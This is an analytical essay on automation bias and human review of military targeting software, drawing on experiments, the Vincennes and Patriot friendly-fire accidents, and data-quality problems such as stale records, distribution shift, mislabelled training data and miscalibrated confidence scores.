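The comparison still suggests where a human check is likely to work. An analyst deciding whether an image shows a missile launcher or a water tanker is in roughly the cadets' position, provided the image is sharp and there is time to look. An analyst deciding whether a building still houses soldiers is closer to the students' position. The roof looks the same whether or not soldiers are inside, so if the file is wrong, the analyst may see nothing on the screen that reveals the error.

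### Military personnel who resisted the machine

Two newer military studies found no sign of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*. The researchers built and tested a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting, and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

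*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

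His criticism is fair, and the sample is by far the largest military one in this literature. But as he describes the study, it measured how the source of the advice affected people's willingness to strike, not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Officers who approve fewer strikes whenever a machine proposes them will stop some wrong strikes and some right ones, and may be no better at telling the two apart.

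An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), did vary whether the machine was right. It tested 81 trainee officers in 2024. They played gunners covering colleagues from 500 metres away and watched video clips of a stranger approaching. The stranger produced a weapon in half the clips and a camera or a phone in the others. Text imitating the output of image-recognition software labelled the scene correctly, labelled it wrongly or did not appear. The trainees could fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

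The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 of the trainees. The labels still made no significant difference, although correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent.

The trainees ignored the labels even though they often could not see well enough to judge for themselves. Many mistook an unusually shaped camera for a weapon. In the researchers' model, when a stranger in military clothing had a wrong label, the chance of a correct decision in clear footage was 94 per cent if he held a rifle and 32 per cent if he held that camera. In blurred footage, the chance with the camera was 20 per cent. Good software should prevent such mistakes, but correct labels did not significantly help the trainees. The trainees also remained highly confident when they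 were wrong.

The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, particularly in the blurred round, and the researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong. Still, the result should worry both sides of the debate, because people who disregard a machine avoid its errors but may also miss a correct label that would protect a civilian with an odd-looking camera.

High stakes are one possible reason for the resistance. Shereshevsky points out that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when a lot depends on the decision, as it does in targeting. Yet Holbrook and colleagues stressed the deaths of children, and most of their participants' answers still changed when the robot disagreed. However, participants who had first identified civilians were less willing to reverse their answer than those who had first identified enemies. People may resist a machine more when it recommends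 killing than when it recommends holding fire. That would be some protection against wrong targets, but it may depend on having first seen civilians there. A reviewer who opens a file already marked as a military target may therefore lack that protection.

### When the machine is nearly always right

Kahn et al. and Holbrook et al. both gave participants advice that was wrong about half the time. No armed force would knowingly field software that unreliable, so errors in real use should be much rarer, which may make them harder to catch.

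The evidence for this comes mostly from outside the armed forces. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that laboratory studies consistently found significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid was constantly highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people who repeatedly check and find nothing wrong learn that checking is not worth the effort, while an aid that sometimes performs badly gives them a reason to keep checking. The comparison was between steady and variable performance, so it does not prove that every gain in accuracy makes people less vigilant.

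*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) shows how people can miss an AI's errors even when they are able to see them. The study asked 169 psychology students to sort 60 images of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. Half the students saw an AI's verdict above each image. The verdict was right for 50 images and wrong for the other ten, which were all of one type with a 60 to 40 split of colours. None of these ten appeared among the first ten images, so the students had time to come to trust the AI.

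Students without the AI misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten images, while those with it misclassified 2.21, about three times as many, although they could see the evidence. They still classified most of the ten correctly, so "rubber stamp" is too strong a term. Results varied widely among students, and those who thought the AI more accurate made more of these errors. Vicente and Matute did not vary the AI's reliability, so their experiment does not directly test Lyell and Coiera's finding.

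In a follow-up experiment, people who had worked with the biased AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. If the same thing happens in a targeting cell, experience with the software could make an analyst worse at spotting its typical errors. The manual process would also be a weaker backup, since analysts who had learned from the software would repeat its errors when working without it.

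Better software can still protect civilians even if it makes reviewers less vigilant. The number of errors that get through depends on how many the machine makes and what share of them people miss. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 20 errors, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 20 per cent, so 16 get through. The second system is still safer, but cutting the machine's errors by four-fifths has cut bad strikes by only a fifth. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for a targeting system.

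In some tasks, people should also leave a reliable machine alone. Perry World House gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The US Navy can tell pilots to do this because it has good evidence that the computer outperforms them in that exact situation. A targeting system may have no such record for the building now on the screen, even if it has been right about thousands of others. Trained soldiers can also rely too readily on automation, as Horowitz and Kahn note of the Patriot air defence accidents of 2003.

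### What remains untested

No published experiment appears to have tested the most important situation, in which serving targeting staff work in teams under wartime pressure and see the machine's answer before forming their own. Each existing study lacks several of these features. The cadets had little time, but they worked alone, for a median of 12 minutes. The Israeli participants used a realistic system, but the reported results concern their willingness to strike. Kahn and colleagues want tests on sergeants and more experienced officers, who may behave differently from cadets in their early twenties.

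The most important difference between these experiments and military use may be the order of events. Kahn and Holbrook and their colleagues had people commit to an answer before hearing the advice, which gives a person a position to defend and a reason to notice a disagreement. In the Maven Smart System, the software has already drawn a box around the object when the analyst first looks at it. Experiments in which people answer first may therefore make human checking look better than it is. In the two studies that showed the machine's answer alongside the image, Vicente and Matute found an effect and the Australian team found none.

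In a team, a second reviewer may catch what the first one missed, or each may assume that the other has checked. Kahn and colleagues suggest that standing procedures could also instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Everyone might then follow wrong advice without any individual being biased, and an experiment on individuals would not reveal the problem.

The military experiments also provide little evidence about errors of omission, such as missing a school that the software never flagged. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these errors because people could correct an answer only after receiving advice. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger in software that sorts information, which may narrow a commander's options before the commander knows that a choice has been made. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander can see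 several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends.

A better experiment is feasible, because armed forces already run large targeting exercises and keep records of past cases. Serving analysts, lawyers and commanders would work in their normal teams, using the real interface, on old cases for which investigators have since established the correct answer. The organisers would randomly assign teams to work without the software, to see its recommendation first, or to record their own judgement before seeing it. They would plant several kinds of error, including mislabelled vehicles, buildings whose use had changed, and protected sites with no warning attached. Some teams would have an hour for each target, and others would have a minute or two.

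The errors would have to be rare, because frequent errors would keep the teams unusually alert, so the experiment would have to be large. If one recommendation in a hundred were wrong, 50 teams reviewing 200 targets each would see about 100 errors in total. That is enough to estimate the share they catch to within roughly ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if teams differ a lot. Repeating the experiment with one error in ten would show whether more reliable recommendations make teams less vigilant.

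The organisers would count the wrong targets each group approved and the valid ones it rejected. If teams using the software at wartime speed approved fewer wrong targets than teams without it, the Pentagon would have the evidence of accuracy it now lacks. If they approved more, or caught errors only when they had an hour to look, a person's approval during a fast campaign would offer civilians little protection.

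## Air defence accidents and crews with seconds to decide

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising automated weapons. Its trained crews work with live missiles and the fear of being hit first, conditions the laboratory studies could not reproduce. The best-documented accidents involve two American systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both ran conventional software, not modern AI, but their crews, like people reviewing AI recommendations, had to notice when the information they were acting on was wrong.

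### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and missiles, and its tapes recorded the sensor readings and many of the buttons the crew pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony for the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

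The crew of the Vincennes had some reason to expect a fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters there. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners.

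Aegis detected the airliner almost immediately, when it was 47 nautical miles away. The airliner's transponder, which automatically answers radio queries about an aircraft's identity, was sending a code in Mode III, a format used by both civilian and military aircraft. About three minutes later, the sailor supervising identification saw a different code on a separate readout, this one in Mode II, a military format. The ship's intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

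The airliner never sent that code. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the readout's range setting did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds the readout still covered the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor announced an F-14, and another operator labelled the airliner an F-14 on a large shared display.

Some of the crew considered other explanations. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the flight schedule, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones and the flight was late. An officer suggested to Captain Will Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged him. The ship repeatedly broadcast warnings on emergency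 frequencies, but the pilot was probably not listening, and the warnings did not identify clearly which aircraft they were for.

In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the sailor coordinating the air picture reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when it was actually climbing. Rogers's main air-warfare adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the correct altitude. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large display he used could not show altitude in real time. He decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first became aware of the aircraft as a possible threat.

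The tapes and the crew's accounts differ on most of the important points:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Often 6,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II as well, with a code linked to F-14s |
| Speed | About 385 knots | As much as 450 knots |
| Route | Inside the civilian air corridor | Not on the centre line, where airliners usually flew |
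| Type of aircraft | None | F-14 fighter |

One man firmly remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The investigators found that the airliner was at that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea.

### Did the crew trust the machine too much?

In Lawfare, Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause of the disaster. She says Aegis marked the airliner with a fighter's icon and the crew deferred to it despite contrary data, such as the airliner's much greater size. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for a Georgetown University research centre, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) instead say that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but that the crew failed to recognise this.

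The official record mostly supports Kahn and her colleagues. Aegis recorded the correct altitude and no Mode II code, but the crew believed otherwise. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. However, Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian either. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify aircraft types. The Mode III code could not show whether the aircraft was civilian, since Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III codes and sometimes followed civilian routes. Crews in the Gulf were also under US orders to treat any aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".

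Crootof's point about size does not fit the record, because the investigators found that radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell how large an aircraft was. Her account does capture part of what happened. Once an operator had mistakenly entered "F-14", the label appeared on the shared display beside accurate sensor data. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that this produced "a positive, authoritative identification". People who seem to be deferring to a computer may therefore be relying on a colleague's judgement that was entered into it.

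It is less clear why the crew thought the aircraft was descending. A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which the sailor coordinating the air picture unconsciously distorted new data to fit the attack he expected. The investigators also suggested a simpler mistake, in which he read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and his colleagues took the figures for altitude.

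Another theory concerns the numbers that ships use to track aircraft. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* describes a reconstruction in which Aegis changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131 to match another ship's, and the old number was soon given to a US aircraft far away. Anyone who asked about 4474 would then have received the wrong aircraft's data. Department of Defense investigators ruled out such a mix-up on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not rule out confusion over 4474.

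Their own timeline gives the theory some support. About two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474, which by then belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for the airliner. The similar speeds suggest, but do not prove, that this query produced the false reports of a descent.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because they would still have faced an unidentified aircraft heading straight for them and not answering. Crist thought the report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing with a Mode III code, and one crew member took it for a regular flight that crews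 associated with pilgrims. But Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

The Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew but faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Hew's *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* argues that a command system can undermine a commander's moral agency by preventing him from finding out whether its information is true. Rogers could have asked someone to confirm the altitude, but the system made checking a separate task when he had little attention to spare.

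### Why Patriot crews approved attacks on their own side

The Patriot accidents in Iraq in 2003 are better examples of automation bias. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed it. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Breaking Defense counts 11 Patriot launches in total, two of which hit allied aircraft.

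Patriot could fight in two modes. In semi-automatic engagement mode, the software identified and ranked threats, but a person had to order each launch (a human "in the loop"). In automatic engagement mode, the software fired interceptors by itself when a target met set criteria, and a person could only stop it (a human "on the loop"). Kahn and colleagues report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile left very little time to decide.

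That setting was reasonable for missiles, but in 2003 most of what flew past the batteries was friendly. The flyingpenguin blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* cites a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, for figures of about 41,000 friendly flights and nine threats. If the software had caught all nine threats and wrongly flagged only one friendly flight in 1,000, it would have raised about 41 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in five would have been real. This error rate is hypothetical, but it shows why a crew could not safely assume that an alarm meant an enemy, even if the software was 99.9 per cent accurate on friendly aircraft.

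In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong identification. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which relied on rote drills instead of practice in judgement, and partly to Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

They also had little other information. According to *Machine Failing*, a British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Testers had already discovered that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, but the Army had neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it. In the F/A-18 case, several Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft generated a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An operator who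 doubted the software would still have had only seconds to find independent evidence, while the screen showed what might be a missile about to kill the crew.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, set out the lessons in *Patriot Wars* (2017), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also warned of a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation, where software handles most tasks but people must step in when it fails, often with little practice at doing those tasks themselves.

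The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That helps only if they have the training and information to judge a target for themselves. The crew of the Vincennes had much more control than a Patriot crew in automatic mode but still shot down an airliner.

### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

Aegis has much the same modes as Patriot, including one in which it fires without a human order, but the Navy uses them differently from the Army. Kahn and colleagues describe several qualified officers and sailors working together to identify each aircraft, which they can do by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Navy training material warns that parts of the equipment may be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's organisation favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy's favoured human decisions, and that neither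 approach rules out accidents.

The contrast is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on a few accidents that happened 15 years apart and involved different threats, and nobody has compared how often each service misidentified aircraft. The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, so it may reflect changes made after the Vincennes disaster. Under the manual, sailors must also assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not return the correct identification signal, so a service can prefer human judgement to a machine's and still teach people to shoot when in doubt.

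Patriot operators needed a reason to doubt the software's label and a way to check it, while the Vincennes crew needed someone to compare what colleagues were saying with what the software showed. Crowe recommended this kind of check in his endorsement of the Department of Defense investigation. He wanted senior air-warfare officers to confirm important reports, such as a descent, as the captain came close to firing. Telling both crews to trust the machine less would have helped the Patriot operators but might have made the Vincennes crew's mistakes worse.

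### Mistakes built in years earlier

In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that many accidents begin when armed forces order software, which is earlier than investigators look. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, contractors then design and build the system, and its users try it only near the end, when basic changes are expensive. He says this leaves crews with confusing displays, undiscovered hazards and known faults that nobody has fixed.

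He found an example in the history of Aegis. Matt Jaffe, who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, was an engineer in the 1970s at RCA, which made Aegis. He argued fiercely with his boss that the display should show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without that feature, operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments, sometimes in their heads. Jaffe recalled that the Navy and RCA discussed the written software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. After the disaster, Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

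A report by Congress's auditors, based on interviews from before the accident, listed many limitations in the testing of Aegis. In sea trials, crews could roughly predict the timing, direction and type of mock attacks.

A Patriot failure in 1991 may be the clearest evidence for Ding's theory, because the crew did not misjudge anything. A timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. A crew in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did leave it on that long, and Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Anyone who knew how crews used Patriot in the field could have corrected the specialists' assumption.

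Ding's naval example is a steering accident from 2017. The destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, killing ten sailors. The captain had put the steering system into a backup mode that let people at different stations take control, and the crew lost track of who controlled which propeller. The controls were on touch screens, without physical throttles that sailors could feel. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this design made the operators' errors more likely. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for human use. When it surveyed crews after the collision, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

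Crew error and organisational culture also explain much of what went wrong. The McCain's watchstanders were severely tired and had too little training on the steering system. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare adviser could have seen the correct altitude by looking at his console, and no change in procurement could have guaranteed that he would look. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished qualifying for his post. In the final minutes he repeatedly pressed buttons that did not do what he wanted, while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon. Poor training, a poor interface or both could explain this.

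Scholars of "high reliability organisations" argue that experienced crews with a strong safety culture can manage dangerous technology, partly by departing from procedure when necessary. Ding cites the McCain as a counterexample. Its captain had grown used to running the steering system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he did not understand some of the system's automated functions. The example is a fair warning about improvisation, but a captain who does not understand his equipment is not really the experienced operator those scholars have in mind.

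The theory is better at explaining why the traps existed than why particular crews fell into them. Ding chose three cases in which something had gone wrong. The waterfall method was standard for military software, so crews must also have used many systems built that way without a serious accident. His one contrasting case is a US Air Force planning tool that helped schedule the evacuation flights from Kabul in 2021. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start, and when the software had trouble handling the number of flights, they made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding concedes this was a single mission with lower stakes.

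A stronger test would compare accident rates across many systems built with and without early advice from operators. The existing evidence still justifies shifting some of the blame from crews to developers. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but Ding found that those responsible for the software faced no such consequences. The official report on the Vincennes does not mention RCA.

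### Friendly fire since 2024

At about 3 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary on the naval blog Station HYPO, cautions that only the cruiser's captain really knows what happened. The bare facts do not show whether the software misidentified the jet, an operator did, or the crew misread correct data, as the Vincennes crew did.

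Even less is clear about the three American F-15Es reportedly lost to friendly fire over Kuwait in March 2026. flyingpenguin discusses them alongside the Patriot accidents of 2003. The comparison is reasonable as a warning, but it does not show that the same thing happened again, what mode the weapon was in, or who first judged the aircraft hostile. On this evidence, the role of automation is unknown in both the Gettysburg and Kuwait cases, so neither should count as an example of automation bias.

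Answering the question takes records as well as witnesses. The Vincennes crew sincerely remembered a descending fighter, but the tapes showed a climbing airliner. Department of Defense investigators could not, however, recover from the tapes what Rogers and his two senior advisers had selected on their own displays.

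## How limits in the data produce wrong targets

A careful reviewer can read a target list correctly and still be misled because the data behind it are wrong, whereas the crew of the Vincennes misread accurate sensors. Arthur Holland Michel, who researches military technology, has written two reports on this problem, the first for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. According to UNIDIR's summary (2021), an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers built and tested it on. Such data are hard to get in war, so Holland Michel expects failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate, which he calls "known unknowns".

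His second report, the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, covers what users of decision-support systems need to know about each output: its uncertainties, assumptions and biases. Uncertainties are the limits of what the data can establish, such as how exact a location is. Assumptions give the data a meaning, for instance that a fast aircraft heading for a ship is a threat. Biases arise when a force uses a system in a place that differs systematically from the one its developers had in mind.

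These limits matter more for some targets than for others. Early in the Iraq war, US forces often located targets with GPS coordinates that were accurate only to within 100 metres. An error of that size may harm nobody in open desert, but in a city it can mean hitting a different building.

### Records that are old, incomplete or kept apart

A target record describes a building as it was when someone last checked it. Confirming the building's location just before a strike does not show whether its use has changed. This helps explain how US records could still describe a school in Minab as a naval facility.

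If 2 per cent of sites changed use each year (a rate invented for illustration) and the records were not updated, about 13 per cent of the records would be wrong after seven years (1 − 0.98^7), or about 130 in a list of 1,000 sites. About 18 per cent would be wrong after 10 years and 33 per cent after 20. Not every wrong record would put civilians at risk, because some sites would change from one military use to another.

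The ages are realistic, however. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, notes that some US target data on Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes on Iran was more than 10 years old, according to CNN reporting relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order is sensible because a missile launcher can move overnight, but it leaves fixed buildings with the oldest records.

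Data can also be current but incomplete. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts that when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. The radar was tracking a real object, but the crew lacked the information to tell whose it was.

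A model can also leave out relevant effects. In June 2015 an air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed 70 civilians. Software had estimated that collateral damage would be low, but its method did not account for secondary explosions. A military official later told investigators that anyone who knew the target was a factory for vehicle bombs should not have assumed the estimate was accurate. The people involved knew what the factory made, but they did not connect that with the estimate.

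Sometimes one part of a force has the right information but another part attacks without it. Before the 2015 strike on the hospital in Kunduz, operators failed to load a no-strike list into the attacking aircraft's guidance system. Holland Michel's ICRC report cites this as one reason the crew mistook the hospital for a Taliban compound.

US target records have a similar weakness. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. A correction recorded in a separate tool stays there until someone copies it across, so several people can review the official record without finding the error.

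### Images unlike the ones the model learned from

An image-recognition model learns from pictures that people have labelled. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr explain in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (2026) that the trained model tends to be reliable where there are many training examples and can be badly wrong where there are few. It gives an answer either way. Developers usually measure accuracy on pictures held back from the same collection, so a good score shows only that the model works on similar pictures.

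*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from December 2021, describes an experimental US Air Force program that performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was about 25 per cent, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer.

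Snow, smoke or unfamiliar terrain can cause the same kind of failure. The war can too, because a model trained on pictures of a street with intact buildings may misread that street after a month of bombing. Holland Michel warns that operators may not notice such a gradual shift until it has caused harm.

More varied training data would help, but armed forces cannot collect it as easily as makers of driverless cars can, because Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. Researchers therefore generate artificial images from real ones. These can show new angles and weather, but probably not features of a weapon that nobody has photographed.

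The labels can be wrong as well. In December 2008, decision-makers approved an air strike on civilians in Gaza after mistaking their oxygen tanks for rockets. If an archive had kept that footage under the label "rockets" and developers had trained a model on it, the model would have learned to classify such tanks as rockets. If the test images had the same labeling error, the test would have counted the wrong answer as correct. Labels can also be inconsistent. If some analysts label pickup trucks with mounted guns "military" and others label them "civilian", the model has no stable distinction to learn.

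Analysts who review Maven's labels can remove only the errors they notice. If developers train the next model on labels that analysts wrongly approved, that model will repeat the same errors.

### Phones and behaviour as signs of membership

Software can count the calls between two phones exactly, but frequent calls do not prove that the owners belong to the same organisation. The owners may be cousins, or other people may be using the phones.

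Holland Michel writes in Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* that systems used in Gaza reportedly treat frequent changes of phone number, combined with other indicators, as a sign that someone is a combatant. But civilians there also change numbers often because they lose their phones or service in the fighting, which makes them more closely resemble the pattern used to identify combatants.

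A US system called SKYNET, which analysed people's locations and phone use, gave a well-known journalist a high probability of belonging to al-Qaeda, higher than it gave many actual members. A reporter who covers militants may visit the same places and speak to the same people as they do, so more data of the same kind would only have strengthened the false match.

Local habits can make other proxies unreliable. Men digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb, but in hot countries road crews also work at night because it is cooler. A farmer may carry a gun to protect livestock.

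It is also hard to measure how often such proxies are right, because reliable lists of an armed group's members seldom exist. Any accuracy figure for a tool such as Israel's Lavender therefore depends on how someone decided who was a fighter.

### Deliberate deception

An enemy has good reason to produce misleading data, and doing so can take little skill. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, eight US Marines had to approach a system designed to detect people without being detected, and they worked out how within a day. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*.

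HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes an account of how they did it. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another dressed himself in fir branches. The algorithm had learned to recognise people walking, and none of the Marines looked like that. A human guard would probably have been suspicious on hearing laughter from the box.

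The test involved one experimental system, and developers could train a newer one on those particular tricks. It also shows only how soldiers can avoid detection, which does not in itself endanger civilians. Civilians are at greater risk when an enemy uses false radio signals to make an ordinary building look military, or when fighters disguise themselves so well that the other side starts accepting weaker evidence. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapons maker who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives where the targets are not camouflaged, but that assessment does not cover an enemy hiding among civilians.

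### What a confidence score measures

Many systems attach a confidence score to each result. For an image classifier, the score estimates the probability that a label is correct for a given image. A score of 90 per cent for "missile launcher" should mean that nine in ten results with that score are correct, but this holds only if developers have calibrated the scores properly and the new image resembles the training data.

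In the Air Force test, the program reported 90 per cent confidence despite its poor accuracy. Simpson found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and blamed the choice of training data rather than the algorithm.

Most of the other faults cannot affect the score, because the calculation does not include them. A model may be 99 per cent confident that a picture shows a walled compound, and may be right, while the claim that soldiers live there comes from a ten-year-old record. The score does not reflect a correction in another database or a no-strike list that nobody loaded. A model that has learned a wrong label can repeat it with high confidence. The journalist scored highly because his movements fit the pattern. When the software fails to detect a person, as with the Marines, there is no score for anyone to question.

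Better methods include comparing the answers of several models, recalibrating the scores, and adding a test that recognises unfamiliar inputs. Any of these might have given some warning about the missile images. Stadelmann and colleagues caution that many existing systems lack these methods, which often need extra computing power and specialist skill, and that a model can still be confidently wrong even with them.

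Displaying every uncertainty would not solve the problem either. Holland Michel's ICRC report notes that a single number cannot express uncertainty about both an object's position and its speed, and that too many warnings can overload the decision-maker. He also objects to the phrase "the machine got it wrong" because the law holds people responsible, not software. But reviewers can correct for an assumption only if they know about it, and he accepts that an operator could not be fully to blame for an undisclosed bias.

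### When most of the sites are civilian

Published accuracy figures for military image recognition are scarce and old. A week into combat trials in December 2017, Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A Lawfare review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven reports that its early detections were wrong more than half the time. The same review describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. No comparable figure for Maven in 2026 appears to be public, and these early results are a poor guide to its current accuracy.

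The two early figures may both be correct. As in the Patriot example, a model that recognises most real vehicles can still be wrong in most of its alerts if real vehicles are rare.

If 100 of 10,000 sites are military, and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both military and civilian sites, it will flag 95 military sites and 495 civilian ones (5 per cent of 9,900). Only 95 of its 590 flags, or 16 per cent, will be correct.

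Suppose a second check is as accurate as the detector. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it passes about 90 of the 95 military sites but only about 25 of the 495 civilian ones, and about 78 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. If it reads the same faulty record that misled the detector, it repeats the mistakes. Many real checks would fall somewhere in between. If half of the false flags came from a record that the detector and the second check both use, about 260 civilian sites would pass the second check, and only 26 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct.

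| Illustration | Military sites flagged | Civilian sites flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| With an independent second check | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| With a second check that shares half the false flags | 90 | 260 | 26% |
| With a second check that reads the same faulty record | 95 | 495 | 16% |

A second signature is therefore weak evidence of an independent check. Two analysts who look at the same picture with the same label may make the same mistake, and two databases may have copied the same old report. A recent photograph taken from the ground would be more independent, because whatever made the old record wrong is unlikely to have affected the photograph.

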